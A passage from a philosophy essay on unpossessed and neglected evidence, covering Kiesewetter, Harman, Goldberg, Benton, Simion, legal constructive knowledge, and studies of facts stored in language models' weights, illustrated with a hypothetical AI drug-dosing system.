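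The repair is to assume that Jill does as she ought, without assuming the same of Jack. Kiesewetter thinks Zimmerman would still need a reason to interpret Jill's question in such a complicated way, because Zimmerman holds elsewhere that even obligations about later acts depend on present evidence. If advice and private deliberation concerned different questions, Jill would change the subject whenever she stopped thinking aloud and turned to Jack, but she does not seem to.

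### Whether the general constraint is circular

The general constraint explains what an agent ought to do later partly in terms of what it ought to do in the meantime. But what it ought to do in the meantime also depends on evidence, so the explanation might seem circular or endless. Kiesewetter replies that it ends with the present. When the question is what Jill ought to do now, she has no time to look for more evidence, so the evidence she would have if she had sought it properly is the evidence she already has.

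Dividing time into steps makes the order of explanation clearer. Let *E*₀ be the agent's evidence now, and *a*₀ what it ought to do now given *E*₀. If it did *a*₀, it would have evidence *E*₁, which determines what it ought to do next, *a*₁. Repeating this leads to *E*ₙ, the evidence it would have when the later action is due, which determines what it ought to do then. The agent may have to look ahead to decide on *a*₀, since a search is worth making only if the result might change its choice. The account is recursive but not circular, because looking ahead depends on how probable the various results are given *E*₀, not on which result the search would in fact produce.

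Sometimes *E*₀ supports two options equally. Suppose two databases look equally promising to the dosing system, but it has time to search only one, and only one contains the warning. On Kiesewetter's 2011 account, an agent ought to do something later only if every optimal strategy open to it includes doing so. Here one optimal strategy ends in recommending Y and the other in recommending X, so until the system chooses a database, neither is what it ought to recommend.

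The procedure also takes *E*₀ as an input and does not determine what it contains. If Jill has to choose this minute, what she ought to do still depends on whether the evidence she possesses includes what she once learned.

### The dosing case with and without time to search

Suppose again that X interacts with one of the patient's medicines and that a drug database contains a warning, but the system's present evidence makes the interaction only 2% probable. If the system must answer at once, it ought to recommend X, which has an expected value of 7.8, compared with 6 for Y.

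A second copy of the system has the same stored information and the same context, but it also has ten minutes and access to the database. Assume that the database lists every interaction and contains no false warnings. There is a 98% chance that a search will show X to be safe, in which case the system can recommend X, worth 10. There is a 2% chance that it will reveal an interaction, in which case the system can recommend Y, worth 6. The expected value of searching first is

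0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92.

This is 2.12 more than the expected value of recommending X immediately, so the system ought to search unless the delay would reduce expected value by more than that. The search would find the warning, and the evidence would then favour Y. On Kiesewetter's account, it is already true at the start of the ten minutes that the system ought to recommend Y at the end.

| Situation | Expected value of answering at once | Expected value of searching first | What the system ought to do now | What it ought to recommend in the end |
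|---|---|---|---|---|
| It must answer at once | 7.8 | No time to search | Recommend X | X |
| It has ten minutes, and delay costs nothing | 7.8 | 9.92 | Search | Y |
| It has ten minutes, but delay costs 3 | 7.8 | 6.92 | Recommend X | X |

Both copies start with the same evidence, yet one ought to recommend X and the other Y. The copy with ten minutes cannot tell at the start which drug it ought to recommend, though on its evidence it is 98% probable that this will turn out to be X. If the patient's doctor asked it at that point, the honest answer would be that it did not know yet.

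Kiesewetter's account and a generous version of the position-to-know view differ when searching would cause a harmful delay. The system could find the warning with one search, so if search results count as things it is in a position to know, it ought to recommend Y. But it ought not to search, and without searching it would have no good reason to choose Y.

An imperfect database can have a similar effect. Suppose the system has reason to consult a database that lists only 90% of interactions and omits this one. A second database includes it, but the system has no reason to open that one. After the first search finds nothing, the probability of an interaction falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and the expected value of X rises to about 9.8. The system has done everything it ought to do, and it ought to recommend X.

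What the system ought to recommend can also change while it waits. If a search takes two minutes and the system has done nothing by the ninth minute, it can no longer find the warning in time. It ought to have searched earlier, but under the general constraint only what it would learn by doing as it ought from now on is relevant, so it now ought to recommend X. Some philosophers would object that evidence an agent lacks through its own neglect should still count against it.

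## Evidence the agent could easily have obtained or should have had

An agent that lacks evidence through its own neglect seems to be in a worse position than one that never had a chance to find it, but it isn't obvious how. The missing evidence might change what the agent ought to do now, or it might show only that the agent failed earlier, when it could still have looked. It might also mean that a belief well supported by the evidence in hand is less justified than it appears, or falls short of knowledge. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a doctor may have been wrong to leave a journal unread last week even if her evidence today fully supports the prescription she writes. Epistemologists have argued mainly about whether such beliefs are justified or count as knowledge, while courts have had to decide who pays when missing evidence leads to harm.

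### Harman's unread letters

Much of the debate about belief goes back to three cases in Harman's *Thought, Selections* (1973). In one, your friend Donald tells you in June that he is going to Italy for the summer, and you see him off at the airport. He wants you to think he is in California, so he writes letters saying that he has moved to San Francisco and has someone there post them to you. In July, two of the letters are in a pile of mail you have not opened. You still believe, correctly, that Donald is in Italy. Harman thinks you do not know this, because of the letters in the pile.

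In another case, a library detective sees Tom steal a book and says so at a university hearing. After the detective leaves, Tom's mother falsely testifies that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. In the remaining case, a woman reads an accurate newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. Everyone else has heard a false announcement on national television that the bullet killed a secret service man instead, but she has not. According to Harman, neither the detective nor the woman knows what happened.

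Harman treats all three as Gettier cases, in which a person has a justified true belief that is not knowledge. So if he is right, evidence you lack can prevent you from knowing something without making your belief any less justified.

Small changes to the cases reverse his verdicts. You know that Donald is in Italy if he wrote the letters but never sent them to San Francisco. The newspaper reader knows about the assassination if a saboteur cut the wire to the television transmitter just before the announcement. Yet if she learned only that the officials had made the announcement, she would no longer be justified in believing the newspaper. So a person can know something even when there is evidence that would destroy their justification if they learned of it.

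Harman also argues that such a requirement is impossible to meet. Suppose a claim *h* has a probability of 0.99, and *k* correctly states which ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. Then "*k* or not-*h*" is true. If you learned only that statement, the probability of *h* would fall to about 0.0001, because *h* is far more likely to be false than this particular ticket is to win. One can construct a similar true statement against almost anything a person knows.

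Harman proposes that anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence also concludes, usually without saying so, that there is no undermining evidence she does not possess. In the three original cases this second conclusion is false, and reasoning that depends on a false conclusion does not produce knowledge. Harman cites scientific practice in support, since a good scientist accepts a result only if she has some reason to think that no undiscovered evidence would overturn it. But he admits that he cannot say what distinguishes undermining evidence from harmless evidence. He also warns that the cases are hard to judge and claims only that we are more inclined to speak of knowledge when there are no letters in the pile, which is weak support for a theory of evidence.

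The cases do not imply that someone who knows something may ignore contrary evidence. If you know that Donald is in Italy, you also seem to know that any letter suggesting otherwise is misleading, which raises a puzzle, due to Saul Kripke, about why you may not throw the letter away unread. Harman answers that reading the letter could destroy your knowledge, and you would then no longer know that the letter was misleading.

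If Williamson is right that an agent's evidence is what it knows (E=K), Harman's verdict would affect what an agent ought to do. Suppose the dosing system knows from a true database entry that X is safe, which makes X worth 10. A notice mistakenly withdrawing the entry is waiting unread in its queue. If the notice destroys the system's knowledge, as Harman's verdict implies, its evidence includes only that the entry lists X as safe. With the 4% risk of error used earlier, X is then worth 5.6, and the system ought to recommend Y because of a notice it has never read. Someone who accepts E=K can avoid this result by rejecting Harman's verdict.

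### Legitimate expectations and the ceiling principle

Other philosophers hold that missing evidence can also make a belief less justified, which they call normative defeat. One version of the view is based on what people are entitled to expect of each other. Goldberg (2017) argues in *Should have known* that a person should have known something if she doesn't know it but would have to know it to meet the legitimate expectations that someone else has, or would have, about what she knows. He argues that this can be true even when her evidence left her in no position to know it.

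Goldberg finds two main sources of such expectations. One is a social practice in which a person's role entitles others to expect things of her, and the other is the more general moral and epistemic standards we hold one another to. Patients and colleagues, for example, are entitled to expect a doctor to keep up with the research in her field. If she still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, because she has missed the widely available evidence that bacteria do, her belief is not justified on his view, however well it fits what she learned as a student.

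*Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had* (Benton 2016) sets out the principle that Goldberg builds on this idea. Let *E* be the evidence a person has and *M* the evidence she should have had but lacks. Her belief can be no more justified than it is on *E*, and no more justified than it would have been if she had acquired *M* and responded rationally. Unfavourable missing evidence therefore makes her belief less justified, even if she had good reason to think it would be favourable, but favourable missing evidence doesn't make it more justified.

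### What an unread report does to a probability

Benton's main objection appears when one measures justification by evidential probability. Suppose an agent's evidence makes a claim 0.8 probable. The agent knows of a report that it ought to have read and has not. On its evidence, there is a 75% chance that the report would raise the probability to 0.95 and a 25% chance that it would lower it to 0.35. The expected result of reading it is

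0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.7125 + 0.0875 = 0.8.

This is the probability the agent started with, because if the agent could expect the report to lower the probability on average, its present evidence would already support a lower figure. The report's existence therefore does not change the probability. Only its contents can, and the agent does not have them.

| What the report contains | Chance on the agent's evidence | Probability after reading | Ceiling before reading |
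|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim | 75% | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Evidence against the claim | 25% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.6875 |

If the report is unfavourable, the ceiling principle limits the agent's justification to 0.35 even before the agent opens it. Benton finds this strange, because the belief should become less justified when the agent reads the bad news, not before. The result in the last column is also odd, because among a hundred claims in this position, about eighty would be true, but the ceilings would add up to less than 69. Someone who could set her credences by the ceilings would be too doubtful overall.

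Goldberg could say that an unread report lowers justification only part of the way and that reading it lowers justification the rest of the way. Benton replies that Goldberg would then need to explain how far justification falls at each stage, which the principle does not do. Goldberg could also consistently deny that degrees of justification are probabilities. But a decision about which drug to recommend depends on probabilities, so this would leave unexplained how the ceiling bears on action.

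An agent may know more about an unread report than that it exists. Suppose the agent learns that several careful colleagues changed their minds after reading the report, which raises the chance of bad news from 25% to 75%. The probability of the claim is now 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.5, although the agent has not opened the report. The colleagues' reaction is ordinary evidence that the agent has. Normative defeat may owe much of its intuitive appeal to cases like this. For example, a doctor who has not read a journal for twenty years usually knows that medicine has changed.

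### Which expectations count

Benton also doubts that legitimate expectations correctly identify which missing evidence matters. A teacher who slightly miscounts her class and infers that she has printed enough handouts may still know that she has enough, even though others can reasonably expect her to know the correct number of students. An expectation can also be legitimate when there is no evidence to find. If someone flatly asserts a falsehood, her listeners can complain that she should have known it before saying it, but nobody can know a falsehood, and there may have been no evidence for it.

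Some reasonable expectations create no obligation. If a professor has always refereed papers within a week, editors will expect her next report within a week, but she breaks no rule if it takes longer. Goldberg says that by expectations he means demands, not predictions like this one. Benton then asks what makes a social practice generate demands, and he thinks Goldberg has not answered that question.

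Mona Simion raises a related objection in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*. On Goldberg's account, a practice entitles its members to expectations if abandoning it would be practically irrational for them. Simion imagines a society whose members make a practice of disbelieving victims of sexual assault and severely punish anyone who stops. Giving up the practice might be practically irrational for each member, so the account could imply that they are permitted to disregard what the victims say. Goldberg can answer this to some extent, because he also lists moral standards as a source of expectations and these condemn the practice, but then the practice itself no longer determines what evidence people should have had.

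Benton's last objection is that it is circular to explain knowledge by the absence of defeaters. Suppose you are sitting in a pub with Blake, and your phone holds an unread message in which a friend says that Blake is at the park. You still know where Blake is. But if your only evidence were a note from Blake saying that he was on his way to the pub, the same message might defeat your belief. Benton concludes that whether the message is a defeater depends on whether you already know where Blake is.

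This is less convincing than his argument from probability. If you read the message while looking at Blake, you would rationally conclude that your friend was mistaken, and your belief would be about as justified as before. The ceiling principle therefore gives the right answer in the pub. The two situations may differ only in the strength of the evidence you already have, since seeing Blake is much stronger evidence than his note.

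### Undeserved knowledge and unstable ground

A critic of normative defeat still has to explain why the negligent doctor's belief seems defective. *Against normative defeat* (Nottelmann 2021) proposes that the people in the supposed examples keep their knowledge or justification but are lucky to have it, or do not deserve it. A student who revises only one topic and finds it on the exam has passed, even though she did not deserve to. Similarly, a doctor who has read nothing for years may know that a treatment works if her old evidence is good and no recent study happens to have overturned it. Nottelmann also argues that, on plausible psychological and epistemological assumptions, normative defeat would be more bizarre than its defenders recognize, whether they trace it to broken obligations or to cognitive malfunction.

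The proposal separates criticism of the person from assessment of her belief. It fits less well with the case of the doctor who is wrong about ulcers, because her belief is false and so she has no knowledge that she could be lucky to have. A defender of the proposal would have to say that her false belief is justified but that she does not deserve the justification.

Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues that Harman's position between these camps is unstable. Harman held that unpossessed evidence can destroy knowledge while leaving justification intact. If that is wrong, either the evidence in his cases does not affect knowledge at all, or it destroys knowledge by defeating justification. Anyone who takes the first option must explain why so many readers feel that you do not know where Donald is. The second option is normative defeat, which Goldberg acknowledges is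 a minority view.

The first option seems easier to defend. You might feel that you lack knowledge because you imagine opening the mail, which really would make you lose that knowledge. Defending the second option requires overcoming the objection from probability, which does not depend on anyone's reaction to the cases.

### Failing to take up what is there

Simion (2024) agrees that neglected evidence matters to the standing of beliefs but explains this without social expectations. *Resistance to Evidence and Epistemic Proper Function* starts from the claim that human cognitive systems exist partly because they produced knowledge in the past, which benefited our ancestors. Producing knowledge is therefore their function, as pumping blood is the heart's. A heart in a vat of orange juice works properly as long as it keeps pumping, but lungs malfunction if they fail to take up easily available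 oxygen. Simion thinks belief works like breathing, so a person's cognitive system is malfunctioning if sufficient evidence for a claim is easily available to her and she does not form the belief.

On this account, a fact counts as a person's evidence for a claim if she is in a position to know it and it raises the claim's probability given her total evidence. Taken literally, this excludes every fact already in her total evidence, since such a fact has probability 1 and can't raise the claim's probability any further. The increase has to be measured against the rest of her evidence.

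Simion is more specific than most writers about what puts a fact within reach. That depends on the kind of creature. A car in the driveway is evidence for an adult that its owner is at home, but not for Simion's three-year-old son, who can't make the connection. It also depends on the amount of information, because nobody can process everything at the edge of the visual field, and on the surroundings, since people can be expected to read the newspaper on the table but not a letter under the doormat. The standard is roughly what an average human being could take up, which leaves open what counts as available to a system that can read a thousand pages in the time a person needs for one.

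An example with two detectives shows how this differs from Goldberg's view. Greg glances around a crime scene, finds nothing, and does not come to believe that the butler did it. Dave searches thoroughly and finds conclusive evidence against the butler, but he does not form the belief either, because the butler is his friend. Both fail to meet the expectations that come with their job, so an account based on expectations alone treats their failures as the same. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* points out that only Dave is aware of the evidence and resists it, whereas Greg has conducted his inquiry badly.

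The distinction also applies to action. If Dave has to decide today whether to leave the butler alone with the next victim, he ought to act on the evidence he has found, whatever he has let himself believe. Greg has no such evidence, and his fault is in how he searched. Feldman would go further and say that whether to look for new evidence is always a prudential or moral question and has no bearing on whether a belief is justified now. Simion disagrees. In her example, Mary's husband works late, comes home smelling of floral perfume, and is often in town having coffee with a colleague, but it never occurs to Mary that he might be having an affair. Mary's trust may be morally admirable, but Simion denies that Mary is justified in believing he is faithful.

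Mary's case supports Simion's view better than the newspaper case does, because Mary has seen and smelled everything that should worry her. If available evidence includes pages the agent hasn't read, Simion's view has the same problems as the position-to-know view, which can count facts as an agent's evidence even when the agent has no time to learn them.

### Where the law draws the line

Lawyers speak of constructive knowledge when the law treats someone as knowing what she should have known. For example, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, gives an injured person three years to start proceedings. The period begins on the day she became aware, or "should reasonably have become aware", of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so it can begin before she actually knows these things.

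An American case shows how a court can treat evidence that someone failed to get the equipment to receive. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March, but a gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. Neither tug had an effective radio receiver. According to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*, broadcasts from Arlington on 8 March had forecast strong easterly winds, and four other tugs travelling the same way had taken shelter in the breakwater that evening, partly because of these reports.

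In the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the finding that the tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked radio receivers. Receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, according to Casebriefs, but tug owners had no general custom of supplying them. Hand wrote, in the passage that Whitney reprints, that courts must decide what is required, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

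Hand found fault with how the tugs were equipped before they sailed. His ruling doesn't require that the masters should have turned into the breakwater on the evidence they had, which pointed to fair weather. The broadcasts matter because they show what the masters would have heard if the tugs had carried radios. The case is therefore good support for the claim that missing evidence can reveal an earlier failure, but it doesn't support the claim that the broadcasts were already part of the masters' evidence at midnight.

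European product liability goes further, because it can treat a manufacturer as having knowledge that no ordinary competitor had. Under a 1985 directive, a producer was liable for damage from a defective product without proof of fault. The development-risk defence let it escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not enable anyone to discover the defect. Britain's version referred instead to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence.

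The European Court of Justice explained how to read the defence in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997, Case C-300/95). The law presumes that a producer was informed of the most advanced knowledge that existed at the time, as long as that knowledge was accessible. What the particular producer knew or could have known is irrelevant, and so are the usual practices of its industry. Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: research published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer would have had little chance of discovering. The judges left national courts to resolve any difficulties in interpreting "accessible".

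This standard is wider than any the philosophers propose for an individual's evidence, because it can hold a manufacturer responsible for knowing about a paper it never saw and had no particular reason to look for. It is also more tightly limited, because the paper counts only if it had circulated widely enough. The standard is meant to divide the risk fairly between producer and victim. Since the victim need not prove fault, liability under the directive does not show that anyone failed to investigate properly.

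The 2024 directive keeps the defence and replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Products now include software, and under the directive's preamble, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The defence refers to the objective state of knowledge when the product reached the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If researchers publish a flaw in the dosing system's software a year after its release, the manufacturer may therefore be unable to rely on the state of knowledge at release. Member states can also opt out of the defence, as *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes, so whether the same ignorance excuses a manufacturer may depend on the country.

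### The neglected bulletin

The dosing case can show what would follow if neglected evidence counted in the present choice. Suppose the system had ten idle minutes and an unread safety bulletin about X. It did nothing, and now it must answer at once. Its evidence makes an interaction 2% probable. On that evidence there was a 90% chance that the bulletin would lower the figure to 1%, making X worth 8.9, and a 10% chance that it would raise it to 11%, making X worth −2.1 and Y the better choice at 6. Assuming that the delay cost nothing, reading first had an expected value of

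0.9 × 8.9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.61,

compared with 7.8 for recommending X unread. The system ought to have read the bulletin, and its neglect cost 0.81 in expected value. This was a failure whatever the bulletin contained, since the case for reading it rested on what it might contain.

Suppose the bulletin contained the bad news. On Kiesewetter's constraints, the system should now recommend X, just as it should once it has let the time for a search run out. If the ceiling principle governed action, the probability that X is safe could be no higher than 0.89, and the system should recommend Y. But a second copy of the system, with the same evidence and the same neglect but a favourable bulletin, should recommend X, and neither copy can tell which one it is. Jackson's case raises the same problem for the Objective View. Goldberg need not accept this result, because his principle concerns belief, but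 anyone who wants neglected evidence to count directly in the choice must accept it.

The negligent system is treated less leniently than it might seem, because neglect limits the evidence an agent has and so can change what it ought to do. Suppose two drugs have a 5% chance of interacting before any check. If a system searches the database that lists 90% of interactions and finds no warning, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and it ought to recommend X, now worth about 9.4. For a system that never searched, the chance is still 5% and X is worth 4.5, so it ought to recommend Y. It may not reason as if it had searched and found no warning. If it can also tell the doctor that it did not check, doing so may be better than recommending either drug.

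## Facts stored in a model's weights

The dosing system's language model may already store in its weights the fact that X interacts with one of the patient's medicines. The system would then have learned this fact, much as Jill once learned something at a lecture. But a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when it matters. Researchers have measured how often this happens, and they can sometimes detect facts in a model that never appear in its answers. It is much less clear which of these facts count as the model's evidence.

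### How training stores facts and loses their sources

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to each token that might come next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how training produces these probabilities. The model predicts tokens in text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in each prediction. Eventually the model gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is the capital of", even though nobody has entered this fact in a list.

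Older expert systems stored facts in lists that a programmer could read. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that a neural network can't be read this way, because single weights do not generally correspond to single facts. Researchers have still found and changed some facts. In an experiment Budding describes, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model then included the Brandenburg Gate when it described a walk to the tower.

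Training rewards accurate prediction of text, so a model can learn a claim without storing its source. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) suggests that showing a model's belief to be justified may require tracing it to training text that clearly states it, or to sound reasoning from established facts. Methods for tracing beliefs to training text exist, but *LUMOS* (2026) observes that studies of model knowledge rarely check what a model saw in training. A model is in a worse position than Ichabod, who has forgotten his evidence but once had excellent evidence, because the model may have learned of the interaction from a careless forum post.

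An unsourced memory can still be good evidence. Suppose that the model, when asked directly, reports an interaction for 60% of the drug pairs that interact and 3% of those that don't. If the probability of an interaction was 2% beforehand, a report raises it to

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.29.

This is far above the 3.6% at which Y becomes the better choice, so the system should recommend Y. Its evidence includes the fact that its memory produced a warning. It may also include the interaction itself, depending on whether such fallible recall can provide knowledge.

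A model may fail to recall a fact stored in its weights, because its output also depends on the context. It may have learned the fact in one wording or order and fail to produce it in another. In 2024 Lukas Berglund and colleagues documented what they called the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail when the question starts from B. For example, a model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there. Many researchers took this to show that models store such facts in only one direction.

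### Encoded facts that models fail to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but cannot reach. They ask a model each question eight times and define its grade on question *q* as

*g*(*q*) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses).

A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in its training data. Both tasks supply the Wikipedia text that comes just before the fact. In one, the model completes the sentence, and in the other, it answers a direct question. The model has to respond without reasoning steps, so that it cannot work out a fact it has not stored.

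A model *knows* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on each of four questions asked without the Wikipedia text. Two questions are direct and two are reversed, and each is phrased differently. This technical use of "knows" measures reliable recall and does not require justification. The researchers test models with and without reasoning steps, which they call "thinking".

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and graded more than four million responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts but cannot recall 25–33% of them without reasoning (26–34% in the detailed results). With reasoning, they still cannot recall 11–12%. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model encodes but doesn't know directly.

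Larger models store more facts, but they do not necessarily recall a larger share of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encodes nor can state falls from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. Failures to recall encoded facts become more common, peaking at 40% of all facts without reasoning and 33% with it.

Obscure facts are especially hard for models to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. But without reasoning, it recalls 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and only 63.3% of those from the least visited. A model might therefore fail to recall a rare drug interaction that is stored in its weights.

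The results also suggest a different explanation of the reversal curse. The models seem to have stored the connection in a form they can recognize in both directions but recall less reliably in reverse. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of encoded facts when the question is direct and 74% when it is reversed. When the models choose from several possible answers, reversed questions are no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they are easier for nine.

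Reasoning helps models recall facts even when no inference is required, and it seems to do so mostly by helping them reach information they have already stored. It recovers only 5–20% of the facts a model has not encoded. In thinking-optimized models, reasoning also makes correct answers more consistent, so Calderon and colleagues reject the explanation that it helps mainly by producing more varied answers, some of which happen to be right.

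The two definitions explain part of the gap between encoding and recall, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would fail to know about a quarter of the facts, since 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. This rule doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 fails on more than a quarter of encoded facts when tested only on reversed questions. All the facts come from Wikipedia, so the percentages may not apply to drug interactions.

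They may not carry over to newer models either, since the most recent ones in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A later experiment supports the distinction between storage and recall but uses older models. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 openly available models only the first token of the correct answer. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

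A first token is also a clue to the answer. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings with incorrect ones for the same type of answer, to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Four models continued the correct beginning more confidently than the incorrect one in about 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence of some stored knowledge, but it doesn't show that every corrected error was a failure of recall.

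### Knowledge that only a probe detects

Around 2023, several groups tried to find out what models know by looking at their hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers, called probes, on these states to detect false statements, while Collin Burns and colleagues looked for patterns that separate true from false statements without using labelled examples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out that sorting individual statements into true and false does not show that a model knows the relevant facts. Its states might only reflect uncertainty, and one can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

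Gekhman and colleagues instead compare possible answers to the same question. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and define the model's knowledge as

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

An external score rates an answer using only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to produce the answer or to call it true when asked. An internal score comes from a probe on the model's hidden states. If the probe ranks answers more accurately than every external score, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

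The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When the researchers ranked the answers by how likely Gemma 2 was to produce them, *K* was 3/8 and the top answer was BMW. When they asked the model whether each answer was true, *K* rose to 5/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, so its *K* was 1.

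On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

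### Whether failed recall explains the gap

Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may often be able to recall hidden knowledge only in the right context. *Inside-Out* gives this some support. Asking a model whether an answer was true always worked better than looking at how likely the model was to produce it, so the models could sometimes recognize answers they would hardly ever give. The study used only one wording of each question, and another wording, or some reasoning beforehand, might have brought out some of the missing answers.

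But failure to produce an answer cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe also did better than the model's own judgments of answers it was given. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found a similar gap: probes identified the right option more often than the models chose it. The models did not need to recall the right option, because it was listed in the question.

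Some gaps of this kind may come from a simple bias in the model's answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it always answered yes. A probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions very well, but so could the difference between the model's output probabilities for yes and no. Correcting for the model's strong bias towards yes raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and giving it four worked examples did almost exactly as well.

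A uniform bias towards calling answers true would not explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because it would raise the scores of right and wrong answers alike without changing which scored higher. In addition, Villuri and colleagues tested logic and simple mazes, not memory for facts. But they found that features such as the length and format of a model's written conclusions could predict correctness just as well as its hidden states could, which is a reason for caution about probes. Another reason is that irrelevant changes to the input can greatly alter hidden states, as *GRADE* (2026) reports.

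Recall could therefore plausibly explain part of the gap, but this is unproven. A direct test would check whether the answers that the models never produced in 1,000 attempts appear after the original Wikipedia text or after reasoning. If they did, the models would have had access to them.

### Three kinds of stored fact

Suppose the warning about X is stored in the dosing system's weights. The model might produce the warning as soon as someone asks about the two medicines, or only after writing out stored facts about each one. Or perhaps nobody has found a prompt that produces the warning, but a probe ranks "X interacts" above "X is safe". The accounts of possession treat these three cases differently.

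| Account | Recalled at once | Recalled only with reasoning | Detected only by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow view | Only while the model is using it | Only after reasoning has produced it | Only if a hidden state counts as thinking of it |
| Wide view | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the probe detects a stored fact |
| Moderate view | Yes, if choosing a drug prompts the recall | Yes, if the model tends to reason about the choice | No |
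| Ability view | Yes | Yes, if the model can reason without help | No |
| Evidence as knowledge (E=K) | Yes, if models can know facts | Unclear before the model recalls it | Probably not |

On the moderate view, whether a stored fact counts as available evidence depends on what prompts the recall. The system may answer correctly when asked whether X interacts with the blood thinner, yet fail to recall the interaction when asked to choose a drug. Calderon and colleagues asked explicitly about every fact, so even a perfect score on their test wouldn't show that a model recalls the relevant facts when making a decision. On the ability view, the interaction counts as available evidence in both situations, which seems right if the system could easily check each medicine for interactions.

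If reaching the warning requires reasoning, the case resembles a database search. Suppose that reasoning would bring out half of the interactions that exist and would never produce a false warning. With a 2% chance of an interaction, there is a 1% chance that reasoning will reveal one and a 1% chance that it will miss one. The expected value of reasoning first is

0.98 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.86,

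compared with 7.8 for recommending X immediately. The system ought to reason first unless the delay would cost more than 1.06. Once it has recalled the warning, every account in the table that allows models to have evidence can count it. The accounts disagree in practice when there is no time to reason. An ability that the system cannot use before it answers gives it no better grounds for recommending Y than an unopened journal would, so the ability view needs a time limit.

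A probe reads hidden states, which are active while the model processes the question. If everything active counts as what the model is "thinking of", the narrow view includes a warning that the model cannot express but excludes one that it could recall in a moment. To avoid this odd result, a defender of the narrow view would have to say which internal activity counts as thinking.

### Whose evidence a probe provides

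A probe's result is better regarded as the developer's evidence than as the model's. Suppose the developer knows that the probe indicates a likely interaction and that it has usually been accurate about other drugs. The developer ought to consider this when deciding whether to let the system recommend X. But the system cannot run the probe, and if nothing it can do would retrieve the warning, it cannot take the warning into account. Saying that the system ought to recommend Y would be like telling Jill that she ought to give A because a neurologist can find traces of the lecture in a scan of her brain.

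The warning is in the model's own states, while the unread journal is outside Jill's head. This difference does not make the warning part of the model's evidence, because Sara's memory of the rain is also in her head, and that is not enough to make it part of her evidence. The probe also adds information of its own, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on answers labelled correct or incorrect, and it learned from them which patterns in the hidden states go with correct answers. The model may contain these patterns without any mechanism that uses them to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers who use probes have long warned that a network may not use all the information that can be read from it.

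Gekhman and colleagues also used their probe to choose among the models' 1,000 answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If a developer builds a probe into the dosing system in this way, the probe's results become evidence for the combined system, even though the language model's weights haven't changed.

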